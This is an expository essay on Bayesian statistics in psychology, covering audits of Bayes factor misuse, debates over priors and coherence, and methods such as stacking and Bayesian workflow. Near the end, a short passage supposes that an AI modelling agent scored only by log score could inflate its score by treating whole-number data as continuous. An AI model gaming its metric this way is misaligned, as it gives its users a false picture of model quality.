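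A sensitivity or robustness analysis, which checks the results under other priors, is most useful when the prior is informative. Of the 30 articles that described their priors as informative, 12 reported such an analysis. These omissions are the users' fault, and they don't always matter. An unreported weak prior matters much more for a Bayes factor than for an estimate, and fewer than one in five of these articles used Bayes factors.

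### Common errors with Bayes factors

Two later audits looked only at Bayes factors. *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor* (Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro, 2022) examined 73 articles that tested a null hypothesis. *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (Tendeiro and colleagues, 2024) extended the sample to 167, by coincidence the same number as in the 2017 review. Tendeiro and his four colleagues first graded ten articles separately, then compared ratings to settle the criteria. They found at least one questionable practice in 149 of the 167 articles.

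| Practice | Example | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting evidence for one hypothesis without naming its rival | A BF10 of 0.19 supports the null | 104 |
| Stating outright that an effect exists or doesn't | Six-year-olds did not differ between two environments (BF = 0.42) | 59 |
| Not mentioning the prior | A Bayes factor with no prior anywhere in the article | 50 |
| Interpreting a result as posterior odds | A Bayes factor of 3.74 makes the null three to four times more likely | 34 |
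| Defining the Bayes factor as posterior odds | A BF10 of 10 means the alternative is ten times more likely to be true | 22 |
| Giving no reason for the prior | A prior stated without explanation | 18 |
| Describing the prior incompletely | A Cauchy prior of unstated width | 10 |
| Reporting only a range or label | Evidence is "strong" because BF10 exceeds 10 | 9 |
| Treating the Bayes factor as the size of the effect | A smaller effect, because BF = 7.5 | 7 |
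| Treating inconclusive evidence as evidence of no effect | No difference between conditions (BF10 = 0.86) | 6 |

The most common fault is writing "the data support the null" without naming the alternative. It is often the mildest fault, because the phrase is natural shorthand and authors can explain in one sentence of the methods section what the null was compared with. But 35 articles reported neither the alternative nor the prior, so readers couldn't tell what the comparison was. The omission matters because the choice of alternative can reverse the result. In the disc example, the same 60 correct answers favoured guessing over one range of rates but counted against guessing when the alternative was a different range.

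Accepting the null outright is a more serious mistake. In the study of six-year-olds, if the Bayes factor of 0.42 compares the alternative with the null, the data were only 2.4 times as probable under no difference as under a difference. Someone who started with even odds should still give a difference a probability of 0.30. Users of significance tests make the same mistake when they treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect, and Tendeiro and colleagues suspect that researchers carried the habit over from significance testing.

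Reading a Bayes factor as posterior odds leaves out the prior odds. A psychologist who gets a BF10 of 4.4 might report that the participant is 4.4 times more likely to be seeing the discs than guessing. That is correct for a reader who started with even odds. A reader who gave guessing a prior probability of 0.9 should still think it about twice as probable as seeing the discs. Some authors may have assumed even odds, in which case their arithmetic is right and their only error is not stating the assumption.

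The Bayes factor, like the p-value, also gives little information about the size of an effect. Wong and colleagues give two results with the same BF01 of 4 under the default prior: an effect of 0.14 standard deviations in 34 people and an effect of 0.07 in 738 people. The first study is too small to support much of a conclusion, while the second shows fairly precisely that any effect is small.

Labels such as "strong" cause problems when researchers use them to make decisions. Gelman argued in his post for the Psychonomic Society that decision rules based on Bayes factors make no sense without some measure of costs and benefits. A Bayes factor of 10 might be enough to choose the brightness of the discs for the next experiment, but not to start selling a drug.

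The counts are inexact because they evidently depend a lot on who grades the articles. The larger sample contains all 73 of the earlier articles, yet the first audit found nine that treated the Bayes factor as an effect size and the second found only seven. The first audit also found 16 articles that drew conclusions from inconclusive Bayes factors, compared with six in the second, which used a narrower definition. The searches were also narrow. Wong and colleagues included the phrase "Bayesian test" partly because it cut the number of results from about 13,000 to about 400. The audits show that these errors recur, but not how common they are across psychology.

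### What researchers think a Bayes factor means

An article may be badly worded even if its author understands the statistics, so Wong and colleagues also ran a survey. They invited authors from their literature search, and 108 completed the survey. The respondents read about an imaginary trial in which drug A had a BF10 of 2, drug B had 20 and drug C had 0.1. They then marked statements as true or false, or said they didn't know.

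According to one statement, drug B was 20 times more likely to work than not. The trial gave no prior odds, so this doesn't follow, but 22 of the 35 psychologists marked it true, as did 23 of the 57 experts in methodology or statistics. According to another, the Bayes factor had disproved the null for drug B, and 23 of the 108 respondents agreed. Only nine took drug A's Bayes factor, which was below 3, to mean that the drug had no effect.

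Of 108 people, 95 agreed that there was evidence for the null in the case of drug C. Wong and colleagues count this answer as wrong because the statement doesn't mention the rival hypothesis, though they acknowledge that some will find this too strict. It does seem too strict, since the description of the trial had just stated the rival hypothesis.

People often misread p-values too. In 2002 Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed psychologists in Germany a significant result with six false statements about it. About 80% of those who taught methodology accepted at least one as true. The two surveys don't show which method people understand better, because they used different statements and only the later one offered "don't know" as an answer. Wong and colleagues add that most psychologists have had formal training in p-values, while many users of Bayes factors probably taught themselves.

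A fair comparison would have to grade articles that use Bayes factors and articles that use p-values by the same criteria. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't show whether psychologists misuse Bayes factors more than p-values or less. It does count against the hope that Bayesian results would be easy to interpret correctly because they answer the question researchers ask. The posterior odds answer that question, but the Bayes factor, like the p-value, is calculated from the probability of data under a hypothesis.

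### Whether the problems are advantages

Two of the auditors had already argued that some of the trouble comes from the method itself. Tendeiro and Kiers (2019), in *A Review of Issues About Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*, listed eleven issues. For example, the result depends on the prior under the alternative, and the test can favor a model that fits the data badly if the other model fits even worse. They recommended putting more emphasis on the posterior probabilities of the models, because only these directly answer the most common research questions.

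The survey supports their view of what researchers want to know. But a posterior probability needs prior odds, which authors rarely discuss. Wong and colleagues found that only one of the 73 articles in the first audit justified its prior odds. A Bayes factor at least lets believers and sceptics apply their own prior odds, which was useful in the argument over precognition.

Don van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers replied to Tendeiro and Kiers in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*. They accepted many of the recommendations but found the article too pessimistic, and argued that several of the issues are advantages. The clearest example is dependence on the prior, which critics consider a fault, but which defenders of Bayes factors value because they want a theory that makes vague predictions to earn less support. Tendeiro and Kiers (2022) defended their main premises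 and raised problems with the reply in *On the white, the black, and the many shades of gray*.

According to *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*, the recommended default prior widths for four Bayes factors usually bias the result for or against the null. A researcher can report such a prior perfectly and still get a misleading answer, so this is a fault of the method, or at least of its defaults. The article also finds that Bayes factors for informative hypotheses, such as one that predicts which of two groups will score higher, don't depend on the prior width.

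In the disc example, suppose the psychologist narrows the flat prior from the full range of rates to between 0.3 and 0.7. The Bayes factor against exact guessing rises from 0.9 to 2.2, but the Bayes factor for a rate above one half over a rate below it stays at about 42.

### Estimation with a spike

The two sides also disagreed about whether the full posterior distribution gives a more complete picture than a test. In the lecture *My Current Views Over the Bayes Factor*, Tendeiro (2019) presented a paper co-written with Kiers. They claim in the paper's title that Bayesian estimation provides all that Bayes factors offer, and more. They argue that a test is a kind of estimation with an unusual prior.

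For the discs, the psychologist could put half of the prior probability on rates between 0.499 and 0.501, and spread the other half evenly from 0 to 1. Kiers and Tendeiro compare this shape to a hill with a chimney. After 60 right answers in 100, the narrow range has a posterior probability of 0.52, the same as exact guessing has in the test with a flat prior. The same posterior also gives an estimate of the true rate, with a mean of 0.55.

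The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't support estimation as most of its advocates practise it. They use smooth priors because they don't believe in exact nulls, and adding a spike at the null value brings the exact null back. The results also depend on the prior again, since someone still has to choose how wide the rest of the prior should be.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the FBST ev for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, Ly and Wagenmakers (2021) criticise a test that uses a smooth prior and measures how much of the posterior lies at values no more plausible than the null value. Its supporters call this measure an e-value, but it is unrelated to the e-values for optional stopping. With the flat prior and 60 right answers, the measure is about 0.04, close to the p-value. Ly and Wagenmakers object that it can't show support for the null, and that a researcher who keeps collecting data can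 eventually reject a null that is true. Kruschke's method avoids the first problem because the researcher decides in advance which effects are negligible.

The chimney also pulls the estimate towards the null, here from 0.60 to 0.55. A recent blog post, Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, criticises robust Bayesian meta-analysis for this. The method combines studies of the same question by averaging many models, and by default gives a probability of one half to an average effect of exactly zero. In the post's example, the true average effect is 0.20. A prior centred on zero reduces the estimate to 0.10, and averaging with the zero models reduces it again to 0.05. A reader could easily take 0.05 as evidence that the effect is negligible. The calculation is legitimate for people who consider zero that probable, but those who don't should look at the estimate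 from the models that allow an effect.

Despite the dispute, Tendeiro, Kiers, van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers, with many others, co-wrote *A review of applications of the Bayes factor in psychological research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023). It surveys six types of application, including comparisons of cognitive models, where neither model has to be a null hypothesis.

### Four teams with the same data

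In *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios* (2019), Noah van Dongen and colleagues asked four teams of statisticians to analyse the same two sets of data. One involved comparing two proportions, and the other a correlation between stress and brain activity in 13 people. Some teams used frequentist methods and others used Bayesian ones, but their conclusions largely agreed. They still argued afterwards about which approach was appropriate.

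This is encouraging, but the teams were experts, and any careful analyst would be cautious about a correlation from 13 people. The exercise also didn't include a case like the 10,000 beer tastings, where a p-value and a default Bayes factor support opposite conclusions. The results suggest that in simple problems an analyst's care matters more than the choice of statistical school. This fits the audits, since most of the errors they found were in interpretation and reporting.

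### Checklists, robustness and recorded priors

Several groups have written guidelines. Depaoli and van de Schoot (2017), in *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics*, list ten points to check, some before fitting the model and some after. Kruschke published reporting guidelines in 2021, the same year as the JASP guidelines. Tendeiro and colleagues list twelve steps for Bayes factors, including explaining the priors, varying them, and reporting the effect size with an interval.

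They demonstrate the steps on a study that compared vulnerability to depression in 110 American undergraduates and 104 Western adults. With the default prior, BF01 was 3.7. It stayed between about 3 and 7 when they varied the prior's width from 0.5 to 1.5. The estimated difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.42. The data moderately favour no difference over these particular alternatives, but the interval shows that a difference of 0.4 remains possible, which readers could not have learned from the Bayes factor alone.

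A robustness check doesn't stop a researcher from choosing the most flattering prior as the main one. Van de Schoot and colleagues warned in their 2017 review that people might nudge a Bayes factor from 2.99 to 3.01, much as they nudge p-values below 0.05. Recording the prior in advance prevents this, along with the double use of data that the 2021 primer by van de Schoot and colleagues calls "double-dipping". But preregistration doesn't stop a psychologist from using a bad default prior.

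There is little evidence yet that guidelines change what authors do. In the 2017 review, 31% of the articles didn't mention their priors and 16% reported a robustness check. In the 2024 audit, the figures were 30% and 16%. The two samples contain different kinds of article, so these figures don't measure a trend. The audit's search also ended in December 2021, too soon to show any effect of that year's guidelines. Tendeiro and colleagues say that their explanations for the errors are not based on evidence. One explanation is lack of space, but only three of the ten articles that described their priors incompletely appeared in journals with a strict word limit.

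## Weak priors and the limits of coherence, from 2020

A prior recorded in advance can still be unreasonable. Gelman and Yao argued in 2020 that the flat prior, the most familiar default, leads to conclusions that hardly anyone would act on. They listed it among the holes in Bayesian statistics, along with the two-slit experiment and the trouble with Bayes factors. The remaining holes mostly concern coherence, on which Ramsey and Savage had based the case for Bayesian inference.

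### A bet at five to one

Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of a treatment, and the estimate is one standard error above zero. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Most researchers would treat this result as noise, since the 95% interval runs from one standard error below zero to three above it. But with a flat prior, the posterior is a normal curve centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, and it gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive. Someone who accepts this posterior should be willing to stake $5 to win $1 on the effect being positive. If the estimate is two standard errors above zero, the probability is 98%.

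Gelman and Yao consider both probabilities too high. Researchers tend to choose samples just large enough to detect the effect they hope for, and they are often optimistic, so many true effects are no larger than the standard error. A more reasonable prior might be a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. If the estimate is b, the posterior then has mean b/2 and standard deviation s/√2, and

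P(effect > 0) = Φ(b / (√2 × s))

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. For an estimate of one standard error this gives 0.76. If that is the true frequency, a researcher who keeps offering the $5 bet will lose 44 cents a time on average.

The last column of the table uses a prior based on real experiments, which van Zwet and Gelman (2020) describe in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*. Each figure is the probability that the effect is positive.

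| Estimate, in standard errors | Flat prior | Normal prior of width s | Prior from psychology replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The experiments came from the Open Science Collaboration, which had repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Van Zwet and Gelman used 86 of the replications and ignored the original results, which selective publication had inflated. In their best-fitting prior, 57% of the effects come from a normal curve with a standard deviation of only 0.7 standard errors. Under this prior, an estimate just significant at the 5% level has the wrong sign about 9% of the time, and researchers should divide it by 1.7. In late-stage clinical trials, which are usually larger, the corresponding figures are 3% and 1.15.

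A normal prior of width s contains as much information as an earlier experiment of the same size that found an effect of exactly zero. The participant's mediocre first day with the discs was like such an experiment, and it lowered the probability of beating chance by the amount in the second row of the table.

### Why a flat prior makes a strong claim

A flat prior leaves almost no probability for small effects, and a very wide normal prior behaves in nearly the same way. With a standard deviation of ten standard errors, the normal prior still gives a probability of 0.84 that the first estimate in the table has the right sign. Anyone who holds this prior should expect, with 87% probability, that the experiment will leave them at least 95% sure of the effect's direction. Few psychologists are that confident before an experiment. If the prior's standard deviation is instead one standard error,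 the figure falls to 10%. Van Zwet (2018) proved in *A default prior for regression coefficients* that, under this prior, the posterior probability of a positive effect is equally likely in advance to take any value from 0 to 1.

Van Zwet also points out that among all priors that are symmetric around zero and never increase with distance from it, the flat prior gives the most confidence in the estimate's sign. It is therefore the most extreme of these priors for a psychologist who wants to know whether a treatment helps or harms. Savage's argument that good data make the prior irrelevant doesn't apply here, because a typical experiment has an error about as large as the effect, while his balance was far more precise than anyone's guess of the potato's weight.

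A defender can say that this is the users' mistake and that Bayes' rule worked correctly. Gelman and Yao accept the mathematics but reply that nearly every textbook, including Gelman's own, recommends such priors. Their assumption about small effects is also well supported outside psychology. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, examined 23,747 results of medical trials and estimated that the median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its true effect.

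The replacement has drawbacks, though. It requires a collection of results that nobody selected for significance, and few exist. And because the prior's width depends on the sample size, the method violates Bayes' rule when new data arrive. Suppose a researcher tests 100 people, then 300 more, on a scale with standard deviation 1, and both groups average 0.10. With a normal prior as wide as the first standard error, updating in two steps gives an estimate of 0.08. Analysing all 400 people at once, with the prior narrowed to match the smaller standard error, gives 0.05. Van Zwet and Gelman accept this and argue that any default prior for such a quantity will be somewhat incoherent. The proof that stopping rules don't matter also doesn't cover priors that depend on the sample size.

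### Whether a person's prior can be mistaken

Some Bayesians have held that nobody can fault a subjective prior, since it expresses what a person believes. Gelman and Yao's reply draws on Gelman's invented critic, who mockingly proposed skipping the calculation and asking for the posterior. They argue that if people can't write down a posterior just by looking at the data, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to have written down a flawless prior.

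But the parts of a judgment can be easy even when the whole is hard. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, whom Gelman and Yao cite, defended Bayesian inference on this ground in 1994. The experiments on medical tests support him. The physicians who misjudged the cancer screening test already had the base rate and the test's error rates, but they needed Bayes' rule to combine them. Their failure to do so unaided was no reason to doubt the numbers.

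So people who can't state a posterior may still have stated a good prior. But O'Hagan's point doesn't support the doctrine that priors are beyond question. If the prior is one part of a calculation, a person can get it wrong, and an absurd posterior is a sign that they did. The physicians also had numbers based on patient records. A psychologist who has to say how strongly each of six personality traits predicts job performance, and how learning about one would change their guesses about the other five, may find the prior harder to judge than the conclusion.

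### A wrong model with a better score

Researchers who compare models by their predictions can make a different mistake. They often use the log score, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. This score is strictly proper, so no model should beat the true one on average.

In Gelman and Yao's example, a crude radiation kit can show only 0 or 1, and it shows 1 a tenth of the time. The true model's average score is

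0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33

A researcher who treats the reading as continuous and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, gets −0.27, which is better.

The mistake is to compare probabilities with densities. The wrong model, a normal curve, has a density of 1.33 at zero, but no probability can exceed 1. Density also depends on the unit, so recording the readings in a unit 1,000 times as large would raise this model's score by about 6.9 without improving any prediction. A fair comparison uses the area under the curve over the values that would round to each reading. The normal model then gives 0 a probability of 0.90 and 1 a probability of 0.05, and its score falls to −0.39.

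Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, found that a 2024 preprint's claimed proof that Bayesian methods are inconsistent rests on errors in handling densities. They explain that changing the scale of the data doesn't change the posterior if the researcher converts every density correctly. They also say that choosing a suitable model is the modeller's job, which is close to Gelman and Yao's point. A researcher can't tell from a few readings of 0 and 1 whether the kit is rounding a continuous quantity or counting whole units.

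### Models that nobody had listed

The deepest objection concerns models that fail in ways nobody foresaw. Gelman and Yao describe research as a series of models, each of which works until it meets a case it can't handle. They compare this to Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Cantor constructed a missing sequence by changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. They suggest that each model's failure similarly points to something missing from every model on the list. The comparison is only a metaphor, but Gelman's models of rich and poor voters did fail and grow in this way.

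Conditioning compares only the models already listed, so it can't produce a new one. A psychologist might assume a constant rate of right answers, then see 25 in the first half and 35 in the second. The psychologist can add learning to the model and start again with a new prior, but the old and new analyses don't belong to one joint distribution. To remain fully coherent, the psychologist would have needed to assign a probability in advance to every model that anyone might later think of.

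Revising the analysis doesn't expose the psychologist to a sure loss, because no bookmaker could have known about the revision in advance. For the same reason, the Dutch book argument also doesn't support the revised analysis. Savage limited his theory to small worlds because of such cases, but statisticians routinely go beyond their small worlds in practice.

Gelman and Yao imagine a program that analyses any data set by assembling models from standard parts and keeping whatever predicts best. They expect it to stall eventually unless it includes a separate component for criticising models. *AutoStan* (2026) describes an AI agent that comes close to the design without that component. It may change the prior, the likelihood or the whole structure of a model, and its instructions make a predictive log score the only measure of success. Because the model file supplies the densities used to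 compute that score, such an agent could in principle raise its score by treating whole-number data as continuous, as the researcher with the radiation kit did. A component that checked more than the score would detect this.

### What coherence is still good for

Gelman and Yao don't think the holes are a reason to give up Bayes. They use coherence to find bad assumptions. The calculation shows that a researcher who accepts the flat prior but refuses the $5 bet holds two conflicting views. The researcher must still decide which to drop, but can do so before collecting any data, by imagining results and asking whether the posterior would be believable. Because Gelman and Yao see a model as "a tool for learning, not a suicide pact", they think consistency is a problem only for researchers who refuse to change their model.

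Another answer is that coherence is an ideal for real analyses to approximate, which is how Gelman treated it in 2008. But nobody can measure how close an analysis has come. Statisticians can often estimate the error in an approximate calculation of a known posterior, but they can't estimate how far their beliefs are from the ones they would have had if they had thought of every model. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) asks whether "any of the glow of coherence" remains when a scientist replaces personal belief with something else. Little of it remains when the replacement is a default prior that changes with the sample size, as the estimates of 0.08 and 0.05 show.

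Sumpter (2026) argues in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* that coherence is not enough, and adds two requirements from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Charity means interpreting other people as mostly rational and mostly right, and triangulation means checking beliefs against other people and a shared world. Suppose someone estimates a football team's chance of scoring from a shot by its success rate so far. If the first two shots miss, the estimate is zero. Being certain that the next shot will miss is consistent with the laws of probability, but anyone who has watched football knows it could go in. David Cox had made much the same demand when he put agreement with the real world ahead of self-consistency. Sumpter thinks good statisticians already try to meet all three requirements when they choose priors and check models, so the practical question is how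 well their methods work.

### Simulating data from the prior

In a prior predictive check, the analyst simulates data from the prior and the likelihood before using the real data, and asks whether the results look possible. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, use an experiment on 20 rats to show how thinking about a prior's consequences can help. Five rats received a toxin at each of four doses, and 0, 1, 3 and 5 died. A logistic regression with flat priors gave a slope of 10.5. At a slope of 10, a dose 2.7 times as large would raise the probability of death from about 0.01 to 0.99, which they considered barely plausible.

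They then simulated new experiments from the fitted model. In one of these, the deaths were 0, 0, 3 and 5, and neither the data nor the flat prior limited how large the slope could be. The program returned an average slope of about 95,000. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 5 fixed the problem and lowered the estimate for the real rats from 10.5 to 6.4.

That is a large change from a prior they call weak, and it depends on their sense of what toxins do. Other analysts might judge this differently, which was David Cox's long-standing complaint about priors. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes software that helps analysts find a prior by having them construct a data set they would expect to see. The software then shows them simulated outcomes so they can revise the prior. But they can't use it to revise the rest of the model, so it wouldn't help a psychologist who had wrongly assumed a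 constant rate.

### Mixing models and discounting data

When every model on a list is wrong, Bayesian updating usually moves nearly all the probability to the one closest to the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend weighting the models by how well they predict in combination. Each model predicts each observation from a fit to all the other observations, and stacking chooses the weights that give the weighted average of these predictions the best log score.

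Bayes' rule and stacking give different predictions for the fair coin that landed heads 516 times in 1,000 tosses. If the only candidate values for the probability of heads are 0.25 and 0.75, Bayes' rule puts almost all the weight on 0.75 and predicts heads with a probability of about 0.75. Stacking gives 0.75 a weight of 0.532 and 0.25 a weight of 0.468, so it predicts heads with a probability of 0.516.

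The weight of 0.532 isn't the probability that the coin lands heads three quarters of the time, so a researcher can't use it to learn which theory is true. Refitting every model once per observation is also slow, though Yao and colleagues have a good approximation that needs only one fit. If the candidates are 0.40 and 0.42, no weights can bring the prediction above 0.42. Yoo (2018) adds in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that a weighted average can't reproduce data generated in other ways, such as by adding two random quantities together.

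Another repair keeps a single posterior but makes the data count for less:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The exponent η is the learning rate. When η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule, and when η is 0, the data have no effect. With η at 0.5 and a flat prior, 60 right answers in 100 count as 30 in 50, and the probability that the participant beats chance drops from 0.98 to 0.92.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; revised version published 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where lowering the learning rate helps a great deal. About half of their simulated points were scattered around a horizontal line, and the rest lay exactly on it at a single spot. Their models ranged from a horizontal line to curves with fifty terms, and all assumed equal scatter everywhere. The horizontal line was the best of these models, but with 100 points the ordinary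 posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly. A learning rate of about 0.4 gave good predictions. In related simulations, the posterior moved further from the best model as the sample grew, so it can't be assumed to converge to the nearest candidate.

Choosing the rate is difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen tried to learn it by ordinary Bayesian inference, which didn't discount the data nearly enough, so they developed a separate method based on how well the posterior predicts successive observations. The best rate also depends on the purpose. In their example, ordinary Bayes did well by the log score but failed at predicting averages. They left open how often real data cause such failures. A psychologist who can see that the scatter is unequal would do better to model it, since ordinary Bayes performed excellently once its assumption about scatter was true.

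### Bayesian workflow

Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues combined many of these practices into a programme in *Bayesian workflow* (2020), then expanded it into a book (2026). An analyst starts with a simple model, tests the fitting program on simulated data with a known answer, fits the real data, looks for misfits, and builds further models in response. The analyst keeps the earlier models because a complicated model is easier to understand when compared with a simple one.

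The book also recommends stronger priors than Gelman used to. In the blog post *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book from Bin Yu, David Spiegelhalter* (2026), he attributes the change to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings didn't hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. He learned from it that prior information is often worth about as much as the experiment itself, and a normal prior gives the two equal weight when its standard deviation equals the standard error.

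Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath call their own workflow "not fully Bayesian" because they don't assume that they have listed every possible model. They also admit that an analyst who expands a model until it fits will rule out patterns that were unlikely but genuine, so the final posterior is no longer correct even in theory. Senn raised this problem in 2013. Gelman and his colleagues would rather put the candidate models into one larger model, or average their predictions, than try to model the revision process.

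Those methods use the same data that prompted the revision. A psychologist who adds learning to the model after seeing scores of 25 and 35 can test it more cleanly on new participants, each of whom must complete 100 trials.
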